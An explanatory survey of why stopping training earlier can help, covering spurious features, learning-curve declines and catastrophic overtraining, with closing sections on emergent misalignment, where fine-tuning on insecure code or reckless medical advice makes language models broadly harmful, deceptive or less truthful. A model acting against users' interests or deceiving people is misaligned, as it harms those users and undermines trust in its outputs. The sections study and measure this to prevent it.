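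A classifier based on shape alone needs a weight of 10 to give the least clear animal a score of 1. A classifier that also uses the ground needs a shape weight of only 3.33 and a ground weight of 0.67. The least clear animal on usual ground then scores 0.33 + 0.67 = 1, and the least clear animal on unusual ground scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. These are the max-margin weights. A classifier that uses them labels every training photograph correctly but mislabels any new animal on unusual ground whose shape value is below 0.2.

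Nagarajan and colleagues proved limits on the spurious weight in terms of a ratio r. This is the size of the core weights needed to fit only the exceptions, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples. For a spurious feature with values of +1 and −1,

1 − 2√r ≤ spurious weight ≤ 1/r − 1

The spurious weight is at least 0.8 when r is 0.01 and must be close to zero when r is close to 1. In experiments on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the weights needed to fit the data grew with the number of training examples. Adding only photographs with the usual ground would therefore tend to lower r and make the classifier rely more on the ground.

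The other mechanism, statistical skew, doesn't require a difference in clarity between the groups. Suppose every animal in the collection has a shape value of +1 or −1, and the ground matches the animal in 95% of photographs. The max-margin classifier now ignores the ground, but gradient descent starts by using it. While all the weights are zero, every photograph has the same influence on them. All the photographs push the shape weight up, while 95% push the ground weight up and 5% push it down, so the ground weight starts growing 90% as fast as the shape weight.

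Later steps favour shape, but they also get smaller as the loss falls. With an exponential loss and infinitely small steps, we can solve for the weights exactly at any training time t:

shape weight = ½ [ln(1 + 1.9t) + ln(1 + 0.1t)]

ground weight = ½ [ln(1 + 1.9t) − ln(1 + 0.1t)]

| Training time | Shape weight | Ground weight | Ground weight / shape weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
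| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The last column shows how clear an animal's shape must be to outweigh misleading ground. The model would classify a new cow standing on sand, with a shape value of 0.3, as a "camel" after a training time of 100 and as a "cow" after 1,000. Stopping early would keep a model that relies more on the ground.

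Every animal in this collection is clear, so validation accuracy is 100% from the first step and would give no warning. A patience rule based on it would stop training almost at once. Validation loss would be a better guide here because it keeps falling.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the same slow decline occurs in a wider class of tasks. The spurious feature's relative influence shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, so halving it requires roughly squaring the training time. The decline is slower when the correlation is stronger.

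They also looked for this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each image in a set and added a spurious feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then made a larger dataset by duplicating the matching copies until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplicates don't change which classifier has the largest margin, so any difference had to come from the path training took. On both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the larger dataset did worse when the spurious feature changed.

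The proofs cover only linear models on deliberately easy tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect other causes of failure in realistic tasks. But the proofs show that a model can use a spurious feature even if it hasn't been trained for too long.

### Why easy features come first

In the last example, shape and ground were equally easy to learn. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier for the model to learn than the core feature. They measure difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers after which the network's prediction no longer changes. They predict the label at each layer from the training examples whose representations at that layer are most similar.

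The experiment used pairs of images, one above the other. Each image predicted the label perfectly in training, but the bottom one counted as the core feature and the top one as spurious. A ResNet-18 was trained on each combination, then tested with the top image blanked out to see whether it had learned the bottom one. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths.

| Top image (spurious) | Bottom image (core) | Validation accuracy | Accuracy with top image blank |
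|---|---|---|---|
| Plane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Plane or car (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.48% |

With the harder top image, the network learned the clothing or the characters, but with the easier one it could only guess once the digit was removed. In both comparisons, the network that learned the wrong feature had slightly higher validation accuracy.

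Murali and colleagues found a similar problem in a network trained to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from the NIH. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so many X-rays of patients with pneumothorax show one. The network's AUC was 0.94 when the patients with pneumothorax had drains and 0.74 when they didn't, with the same healthy patients in both tests.

Pneumothorax is hard to see even for radiologists, yet the network reached its final prediction for many X-rays in the first few layers, which is called a low prediction depth. This pattern was visible after one epoch and changed little afterwards. Heat maps showed that these layers responded to chest drains and other irrelevant marks. In all the experiments, signs of the spurious feature appeared within two epochs, but the accuracy and AUC curves didn't reveal it. A low prediction depth is only a reason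 for suspicion, though, because some tasks really are easy.

A network may not learn the core feature until much later. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on artificial data, with fresh examples at every step. Adding a spurious feature made the networks learn the core feature later, and the delay grew sharply once the spurious feature's correlation with the label passed a certain strength. But even when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly. A developer who stopped during the delay would have kept a worse model. When the dataset was limited, the slower learning also led to worse final performance.

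More training doesn't always lead a network to learn the core feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, and a third input almost always matches the label. They proved that a two-layer network learns to use the third input first and exponentially fast. Once the network is confident about the common examples, where the third input matches the label, those examples produce very little gradient, and the network stops making progress on the same-or-different rule. After as much training as it would need to learn the task if the third input were absent, its accuracy is close to 100% on the common examples and close to zero on the exceptions.

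The proof requires exceptions to be extremely rare. In simulations with more exceptions, the networks later learned the real task but kept the spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues also found that networks retained spurious features after learning the core one. On some of their tasks, the networks learned both at the same time, so networks don't always learn the spurious feature first.

This makes it difficult to use early training to find the exceptions. Some correction methods give more weight to examples that an early version of the model gets wrong. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, points out that the developer has to choose the right epoch, usually with validation data labelled by group. Kumar instead blurred the training images after training had finished and recorded which predictions changed. In bird photographs where the background usually matched the kind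 of bird, predictions changed for about 70% of the exceptions and 3.5% to 7.3% of the common examples. Retraining with more weight on the images whose predictions changed raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. This was one run on one dataset, but it suggests that a fully trained model can still help identify the exceptions.

### When the harm comes late

A spurious feature, like an informative one, can be slow to take effect. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained small convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A single coloured pixel in the top left corner of each training image indicated which group the digit belonged to. Monin measured accuracy after every training step, both on images with the pixel and on the same images without it.

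In many runs, the two accuracies rose together for hundreds of steps before a lasting gap opened. The networks apparently learned something about the digits first and came to depend on the pixel only later, possibly because one pixel is such a small part of the image that the network needs time to find it. In these runs, an earlier checkpoint would have worked better on images without the pixel, but a validation set containing the pixel would not have shown this.

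Monin then tested whether a simple statistical model could predict the gap before it opened. The model used nine measurements from training, including the loss, the size of the gradient and the network's average confidence. For each, it used the latest value and the mean, spread and trend over the previous 100 steps. The task was to predict whether a gap of more than 5 percentage points would open within the next 200 steps and persist. Such a gap opened in half of the test cases, so guessing would score 0.50.

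| Information used for prediction | Held-out convolutional networks | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training steps only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All nine measurements | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Confidence and entropy only | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Weights and gradients only | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The model predicted 74% of cases correctly on convolutional networks it hadn't seen before, and 71% to 72% on two further batches of runs. Accuracy fell to 63% when it used only the latest values rather than their history. In runs where no gap appeared, the model gave a false warning about 3% of the time with the history, and at least 75% of the time with only the latest values.

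Accuracy fell to 58% on networks with a different architecture, which had no convolutional layers. Measurements of weights and gradients did worse than guessing on these networks, probably because the usual size of weights and gradients depends on the architecture. Measurements of confidence and entropy (how uncertain the predictions are) worked almost equally well on both architectures.

These results come from tiny networks and a pixel that matched the label perfectly, so they are weak evidence about larger models or weaker correlations. They also don't show how often harm comes late, because Monin excluded runs in which the gap opened within the first 500 steps. Selecting the runs and defining the gap required images without the pixel, and a developer who didn't know about the shortcut wouldn't have those images. A gap opened in every run with the second architecture, so the rate of false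 warnings for that architecture is unknown.

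## Are there declines that neither explanation covers?

More data can make a model worse even when every label is correct, no earlier stopping point would be better, and the model has only one feature to use. Theorists have built small examples where this happens, and real datasets show declines that researchers can't fully explain. In a different case, a language model keeps improving throughout pretraining but does worse after fine-tuning.

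### A rare example that spoils the fit

*Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) gives an example that uses a model with a single weight. The model multiplies the input by this weight to predict the label, and the correct label is always 1. Almost every data point has an input of 0.1, but one in 100,000 has an input of 1. The common points need a weight of 10, while the rare ones need a weight of 1. Training finds the weight that minimizes squared error on the training set, and squared error is also the measure of performance.

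Usually the training set contains only common examples. The weight is then 10, which gives no error on common examples and a squared error of 81 on rare ones. If the set contains one rare example and m common ones, the weight is

(1 + 0.1m) / (1 + 0.01m)

and the squared error on a common example is 0.81/(1 + 0.01m)². An example's pull on the weight grows with the square of its input, so one rare example pulls as hard as 100 common ones.

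| Training examples | Chance of a rare one | Error on common examples if there is one | Expected error × 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.81 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.68 | 87.8 |
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.36 | 99.2 |
| 99 | 0.1% | 0.21 | 101.4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.007 | 87.6 |
| 9,000 | 8.6% | 0.0001 | 81.8 |

The expected error rises by 24% between 1 and 99 examples, and the developer needs about 9,000 examples to bring it back to its starting level. Each new example raises the chance of including a rare one by about the same amount, but the damage a rare one does shrinks only slowly at first.

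This decline happens because the model can't represent the truth, which is that the label is 1 whatever the input. It isn't double descent, because there is no label noise and a model with one weight passes its interpolation threshold almost immediately. Stopping earlier wouldn't help either, because gradient descent starts at zero and passes through smaller weights on its way up, and those predict the common examples even less well. Adding a constant to the prediction would solve the problem here, but Loog and colleagues also found an example with three kinds of input where a model with a constant gets worse.

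They proved that the same thing can happen at any dataset size. For every n, there is a problem in which example n + 1 raises the expected loss of a linear model that has no constant and minimises squared error, absolute error or hinge loss (a common loss for classifiers). With squared error, the peak comes later as the common input moves closer to zero. It comes near 100 examples when the input is 0.1 and near 10,000 when it is 0.01, provided that the rare examples are rare enough. Learning theory guarantees that an upper limit on the error shrinks as data accumulate, but the error itself can rise as long as it stays below that limit.

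With absolute error, the curve can have a sawtooth shape. Suppose 10% of examples are now of the rare kind. The best weight for the training set is 1 if it has at least one rare example for every ten common ones, and 10 otherwise. With 11 examples, a single rare one is enough to set the weight to 1, which is the better weight overall. With 12, a single rare one is no longer enough, because the other 11 are common, so the weight is 10. The expected error therefore jumps from 0.838 to 0.869 at the 12th example, falls for a while, and jumps again at the 23rd.

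Regularisation doesn't always help. In one of the examples, the error fell steadily with more data when there was no penalty, but adding a small ridge penalty that shrank as the dataset grew made the error rise at some sizes. The guarantee for ridge regression described earlier doesn't cover a penalty chosen this way.

### When training minimises one thing and developers measure another

Developers usually judge a classifier by its error rate but train it to minimise a different loss. This mismatch can cause what Marco Loog and Robert Duin called dipping, where the error rate reaches its minimum at some finite dataset size, then rises and never returns to that minimum, even with unlimited data.

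Suppose a nearest-centroid classifier has to tell cows from camels by a single measurement. It averages the training examples of each class and gives a new example the label of the closer average. Cows and camels are equally common. The measurement is always 1 for cows, while for camels it is 0 in 90% of cases and 30 in the other 10%.

With one training example of each animal, the camel's value has a 90% chance of being 0. The classifier then mislabels only the camels at 30, which are 5% of all animals. If the camel's value is 30, the classifier mislabels all the camels at 0, which are 45% of all animals. The average error rate is 9%. With ten examples of each, at least one camel at 30 has a 65% chance of pulling the camel average above 1, and the average error rate is 31%. With unlimited data, the camel average is 3 and the error rate is 45%.

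Separating the animals at 0.5 would give an error rate of only 5%, and the nearest-centroid method can produce that boundary. More data moves the method away from it because an average minimises squared distance, not the number of mistakes. The model is also too simple to separate the animals perfectly, because it has only one boundary and camels lie on both sides of cows. Loog and colleagues point out that dipping depends on both the mismatched objective and the overly simple model. The method has no training steps, so there is no earlier checkpoint to restore.

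### How often this happens on real data

Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, built a database of learning curves to measure how common such declines are, which constructed examples can't show. They trained 28 standard learning methods on 265 public classification datasets of tabular data, starting with 16 examples and increasing the number by about 9% at a time. They repeated each measurement on 25 random splits of the data, using 600,000 hours of processor time in total.

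A measured curve always wobbles, so they needed a strict test for real declines. For each curve, they found the two dataset sizes with the largest rise in average error from the smaller to the larger, then used a paired t-test to check whether the rise was consistent across the 25 splits. Picking the largest of many differences makes flukes more likely, so they divided the usual 5% significance level by the number of possible pairs. A curve with 50 sizes has 1,225 pairs, so a rise would count only if chance alone would produce one that large less than about 0.004% of the time.

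Yan and colleagues focused on 72 carefully selected datasets. About 14% of the learning curves were "ill-behaved", but some of these never got worse and only had an unusual shape, such as a sudden improvement after a long plateau. Error rose significantly in 11.1% of the curves, compared with 5.1% under the same test in an earlier version of the database with fewer dataset sizes. In 7.1% of curves, error at the largest size was significantly higher than at an earlier size. They count this as dipping, although some of these curves might have recovered with more data. In an overlapping 4.4%, error rose to a peak and then fell.

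The problem was concentrated in a few methods. These are the shares of ill-behaved curves in the full database:

| Method | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 45.7% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 27.9% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 24.9% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% |
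| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Decision tree | 1.5% |

Yan and colleagues left quadratic discriminant analysis out of their main results because some of its curves weren't reproducible. They also left out a dummy method that always predicts the most common label, although 60% of its curves were ill-behaved. The test for ill-behaved curves checks whether a change is real, not whether it is large enough to matter.

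Some of these declines have familiar causes. Linear discriminant analysis peaked when the number of examples roughly equaled the number of input variables, as double descent predicts. Some of the neural network's peaks came from how batch size interacted with dataset size, which is a fault in the training procedure. Most of the sigmoid support vector machine's declines were dips. Yan and colleagues describe the causes of the ill-behaved curves as an open problem.

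One simple possible cause is input variables with very different scales, such as age in years and income in dollars. Scaling every variable to a range from 0 to 1 left the share of curves with a rise almost unchanged, at 11.2%. Standardising, which gives each variable a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, reduced it to 9.2%. Scaling to a fixed range removed almost all the rises for the ridge classifier, and standardising removed most of them for the neural network, but neither method worked reliably for both. The nearest-centroid method got worse with scaling.

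Yan and colleagues used the software's default settings throughout, and tuning might remove some of these declines, as it can for ridge regression. The 11% is therefore a fair estimate for untuned methods on small tables of data, but it is weak evidence about carefully tuned models or large neural networks.

### A better base model that fine-tunes worse

Catastrophic overtraining, Springer and colleagues' name for the decline that appears after a model is later modified, occurs at a much larger scale. They studied OLMo-1B, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned several checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for teaching a model to follow instructions, using the best learning rate (step size) for each.

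Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving on every benchmark up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, level with the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining.

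The result depended on the fine-tuning task. When Springer and colleagues taught the checkpoints to answer questions about images, performance on that task kept improving with longer pretraining. But the later checkpoints also forgot more of what they had known, and they ended up worse than the earlier ones on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still decline with more data, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7B model, and the decline in the 1B model began at around 2,500 per parameter. We don't know whether the ratio of tokens to parameters determines where the decline starts.

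### Why sensitivity grows

To study the cause, Springer and colleagues trained small models (15 to 90 million parameters) from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse the models predicted text from the same source. For a given amount of noise, the damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity.

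A noisy model's error is the original model's error plus the damage from the noise. During pretraining, the original model's error falls while the damage rises. At first the improvement outweighs the added damage, but eventually the damage grows faster, so the total error follows a U-shaped curve. With more noise, the minimum comes earlier.

Springer and colleagues also proved that this happens in a two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time from strongest to weakest. Let σ be the strength of a feature, d the number of inputs and γ² the variance of the noise in each weight. Learning the feature reduces the error before noise by σ², but the noise in each layer then multiplies the learned feature, which increases the error caused by noise by 2dγ²σ. Learning the feature therefore reduces the total error only if σ is greater than 2dγ².

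Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5 and the features have strengths of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Leaving out a constant that is the same in every row, the errors are:

| Features learned | Error without noise | Damage from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The fourth and fifth features are real and useful, and an unmodified model should learn them. They make the modified model worse because they are too weak for their benefit to outweigh the damage they allow. The wrong-feature explanation doesn't apply because none of these features is spurious.

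Fine-tuning changes the weights more systematically than noise does, but the theory gives a similar result. In the linear network, fine-tuning can't alter a feature the model hasn't learned, but it moves the strength of a learned feature to whatever the new task requires. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.4 in pretraining and the new task needs a strength of 1. A model that never learned the feature has an error of 0.4² = 0.16 from it on the original task. A model that learned it and was then fine-tuned has an error of (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. Springer and colleagues proved that a decline is inevitable if the two tasks differ enough and nothing restrains the fine-tuning. A penalty for moving away from the original weights delays the decline, but the model learns the new task less well.

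Experiments with the 30-million-parameter models showed the same conflict. With a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. Lowering the rate reduced the damage but often gave worse results on the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for the new task, longer pretraining still eventually made the models worse at predicting web text after four of the six fine-tuning tasks. Performance on the new task itself eventually declined in two.

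### More tokens or a lower learning rate?

The public OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one pretraining run. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the later checkpoints had both seen more tokens and reached a lower learning rate. Either change could have made them more sensitive.

Springer and colleagues dealt with this in their small models by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, whatever its length. Sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But a longer run with this kind of schedule also takes more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes.

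Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, 2026) attribute the problem mainly to the falling learning rate. They measured sharpness, how steeply a model's loss rises as its weights change, by adding a little noise to the weights and comparing the predictions. Two of their models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Both models' sharpness stayed roughly flat until the rate began to fall, then rose rapidly. At that point, SmolLM3 also began to forget much more during fine-tuning. If the number of tokens were the main cause, we would expect sharpness to rise steadily throughout pretraining.

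Rofin and colleagues tried to confirm this but failed. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness was about the same in both runs and even fell slightly. They suspect that 2,000 steps were too few or that switching to different training text affected the result. They accept that their evidence for a causal link is only correlational.

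Research on compression suggests the same. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that the damage from quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, rises abruptly once the learning rate falls, regardless of how much data the model has seen. It argues that earlier work linking this damage to dataset size had mostly confused the effect of dataset size with that of the falling learning rate.

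In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without lowering the learning rate. The table compares the constant rate with whichever falling schedule did best on each measure.

| Model | Validation loss | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
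| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| 1B, trained on 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 points | +0.7 points |

In every row, the model that looked worse after pretraining was better after fine-tuning. The gains are small, but they also appeared when Yano and colleagues added another stage of training before fine-tuning. Models trained with a falling learning rate were two to three times as sharp as those trained at a constant rate. The study compared learning-rate schedules, not lengths of training, so it doesn't show whether a model trained at a constant rate would also start to decline after enough tokens.

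The number of tokens may still matter. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a group that includes some of the original researchers, trained models with 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens. They explain the damage from fine-tuning with an approximation:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature in that direction

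With standard training, the curvature grew as the number of tokens increased. Shortening the final period of training, when the learning rate falls, also reduced forgetting. Loss before fine-tuning was lowest when this period took up 20% of training, but forgetting was lowest at 5%, the shortest length tested. These results are compatible if longer training and lower learning rates both increase curvature. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train models on different numbers of tokens with the same final learning rate and the same number of steps spent lowering it.

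Another group, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), reproduced the original decline in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints in the ordinary way, performance fell as pretraining got longer. However, their checkpoints came from the same public run, so the replication has the same confounding factor. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports a related result, that longer pretraining can make language models less stable under small disturbances during fine-tuning, whereas it made small image models more stable.

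### Does this count as bad stopping?

If the goal is a model that follows instructions well after fine-tuning, OLMo-1B's developer stopped pretraining too late. By this measure, the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens was better than the final one from 3 trillion.

But ordinary early stopping, which tracks the base model's performance, would not have caught the decline, because that performance was still improving when training ended. To find the peak, a developer would have to fine-tune a series of checkpoints and plot the results, and the peak would apply only to that kind of fine-tuning. In the linear example, the best point is after three features when 2dγ² is 0.5, but after two when it is 0.7. In the experiment with images, the best checkpoint for answering questions about images was not the best one for physical reasoning.

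Evidence also suggests that developers can avoid the decline without shortening pretraining. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which at each step finds a small change in the weights that would raise the loss, then trains the model to keep the loss low despite that change. Fine-tuning on code raised this model's loss on the original text by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally trained model that learned the new task equally well.

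Watts and colleagues found that sharpness-aware models forgot less than standard models with the same loss before fine-tuning, which suggests that the method doesn't just learn more slowly and so act like early stopping. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, standard models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to around 3.43, while the sharpness-aware ones kept improving up to the longest runs. When they applied the method only to a late stage of training in a 1-billion-parameter model, it reduced forgetting by 22% to 35% on three datasets but didn't help on a fourth, a collection of texts about music.

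Patil and colleagues kept the same checkpoints and changed only the fine-tuning. They began with the pretraining loss and gradually shifted the weight to the fine-tuning loss, rather than switching abruptly to the new data. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout also helped. With these methods, performance held steady or rose as pretraining got longer. On Tulu-v1, one of their two instruction datasets, the last checkpoint gave the best result. A developer who blamed the length of pretraining would have discarded that checkpoint.

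## If stopping earlier prevents the harm, was stopping the cause?

When an earlier checkpoint avoids a harm that the final model shows, training may have gone on too long, or the model may have been learning a wrong rule and stopping early interrupted it. The success of early stopping is compatible with either explanation. This ambiguity is central to the dispute over emergent misalignment in language models.

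### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour in a language model after fine-tuning on one narrow task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on the validation set. But it also gave harmful answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did.

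Two control experiments help explain this. Models fine-tuned in much the same way on secure code didn't show the effect. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, such as to teach a class. Since the code in the second control was identical, Betley and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from the apparent intent behind the answers.

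Every example in the original dataset fits both a narrow rule, to write insecure code when a user asks for code, and a broad one, to act against the user's interests in general. The original CoinRun levels had the same ambiguity, since reaching the coin always meant reaching the end. The broad rule works like a spurious feature. It no longer fits in the teaching version, where users get what they asked for. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient, which may be why training tends to find it.

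Betley and colleagues also tested checkpoints taken every ten steps from another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Models trained on secure and insecure code differed on the coding task before step 40, but their answers to other questions diverged only after about step 40. Performance on the coding task kept improving after that. They concluded that the skill and the harm were too closely linked for early stopping to be a simple remedy.

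### Looking for a safe checkpoint

Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar delay and drew the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. For comparison, they trained each model on secure code, and they repeated almost every experiment with a second random seed.

Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions for misalignment from 0 to 10. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

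They counted a run as misaligned if the model trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. Seven of the 23 runs met this criterion: both seeds of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and one seed each of three other models. For each of these runs, they looked for the latest checkpoint with no significant difference from the secure-code model. The last column of the table gives the share of the final model's skill at writing insecure code that this checkpoint had reached.

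| Affected run | Latest safe step, out of 40 | Task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, the safe checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task. OpenAI doesn't provide checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default. GPT-4o's difference from the secure-code model shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and it kept 97.7% of its task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of continuing to train a model that has nearly learned its task.

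Each run made only one pass over the data, with 128 examples per step, so this isn't overtraining in the classical sense. A model stopped at step 8 had trained on 1,024 examples, and the full run added another 4,376. The extra data could explain the harm just as well as stopping too late could.

The checkpoint called "safe" may still have a small effect, because a test of 720 completions per model can miss one. The evidence that it is safe also comes from the same scores used to select it. A developer would want to test the checkpoint again on new prompts.

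Finding these checkpoints also required measuring the harm itself, because validation loss on insecure code tracks only the task. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tries to make this easier by predicting the misalignment rate from changes in a model's internal activity. It counts a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned, as was true of 217 of the 468 checkpoints tested. A simple version that used only how far the activity had moved along one main direction classified 88.7% of the checkpoints correctly but missed 18.9% of the dangerous ones.

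### What the secure-code comparison rules out

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model look misaligned. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B seemed to show emergent misalignment after training on several ordinary datasets, because the usual evaluation wrongly counts some responses as misaligned. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 22% of the time even after training on secure code. Without the secure-code comparison, they would have blamed the insecure code for all the misalignment.

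Comparing a model only with its original version can also hide part of the harm. GPT-4o originally scored 75.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It scored 83.0% after training on secure code and 63.5% after training on insecure code. Training on insecure rather than secure code therefore lowered the score by 19.5 percentage points, although the result was only 12 points below the original.

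The secure-code models started from the same point and trained for just as long without showing the effect, so long training alone isn't enough to produce it. The harm needs both the insecure examples and enough steps, and a developer can prevent it either by stopping earlier or by switching to secure code. The success of early stopping therefore doesn't show that the number of steps, rather than the examples, was the cause.

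### Where no checkpoint was good enough

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice. This time all 12 became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of training complete. In 11 models, the latest safe checkpoint came at step 4 or earlier, when on average only 38.6% of the eventual fall in training loss had occurred. The twelfth, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, had no safe checkpoint.

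These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for code, because they measure training loss rather than skill at the task. A model might reliably give reckless advice long before its loss stops falling. But the overall difference is large, and Schreiber and Goldstein offer a plausible reason. Some of the unfinished sentences are about human safety, so a model that has learned to give dangerous medical advice has already learned much of what the test counts as misalignment. Stopping earlier can't prevent that part of the harm unless it also keeps the model from learning the task.

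Truthfulness was easier to preserve. Seven of the medical models became less truthful, and four of these had a checkpoint that avoided the decline after at least 90% of the drop in loss. Schreiber and Goldstein report this share as 67% because they leave out the model with no safe checkpoint. Including it gives 57%.

Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 of the runs on insecure code. In 11 of them, a developer could have avoided the decline by stopping earlier, with more than 90% of the task learned. In the other two, stopping early enough would have meant losing most of the task, because the decline began almost immediately. The last safe checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned 5.9% of the task, and that of Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of it. Schreiber and Goldstein call this pattern "Generalize-First", because the model seems to learn something general, such as being deceptive, and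 to write insecure code as a special case of it.

The run with DeepSeek-V3.1-Base also shows there may be no single best stopping point. The model's truthfulness declined soon after step 3, but its scores on the unfinished sentences stayed close to those of the secure-code model until step 36. A developer who monitored only the sentences would have chosen a checkpoint that was much less truthful than an earlier one.

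Safe stopping points may not carry over between datasets either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few examples of good behaviour seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Even response length can therefore change how quickly misalignment appears to come and go.

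### Prevented or only hidden?

An early checkpoint may behave well because it never learned the broad rule, or because it learned it too weakly for ordinary questions to reveal it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by giving models instructions designed to provoke misalignment, such as telling them to be evil. The table shows the percentage of misaligned completions under these instructions.

| Model and instruction | Secure code | Stopped early | Fully trained |
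|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, told to be evil | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, several hostile instructions | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

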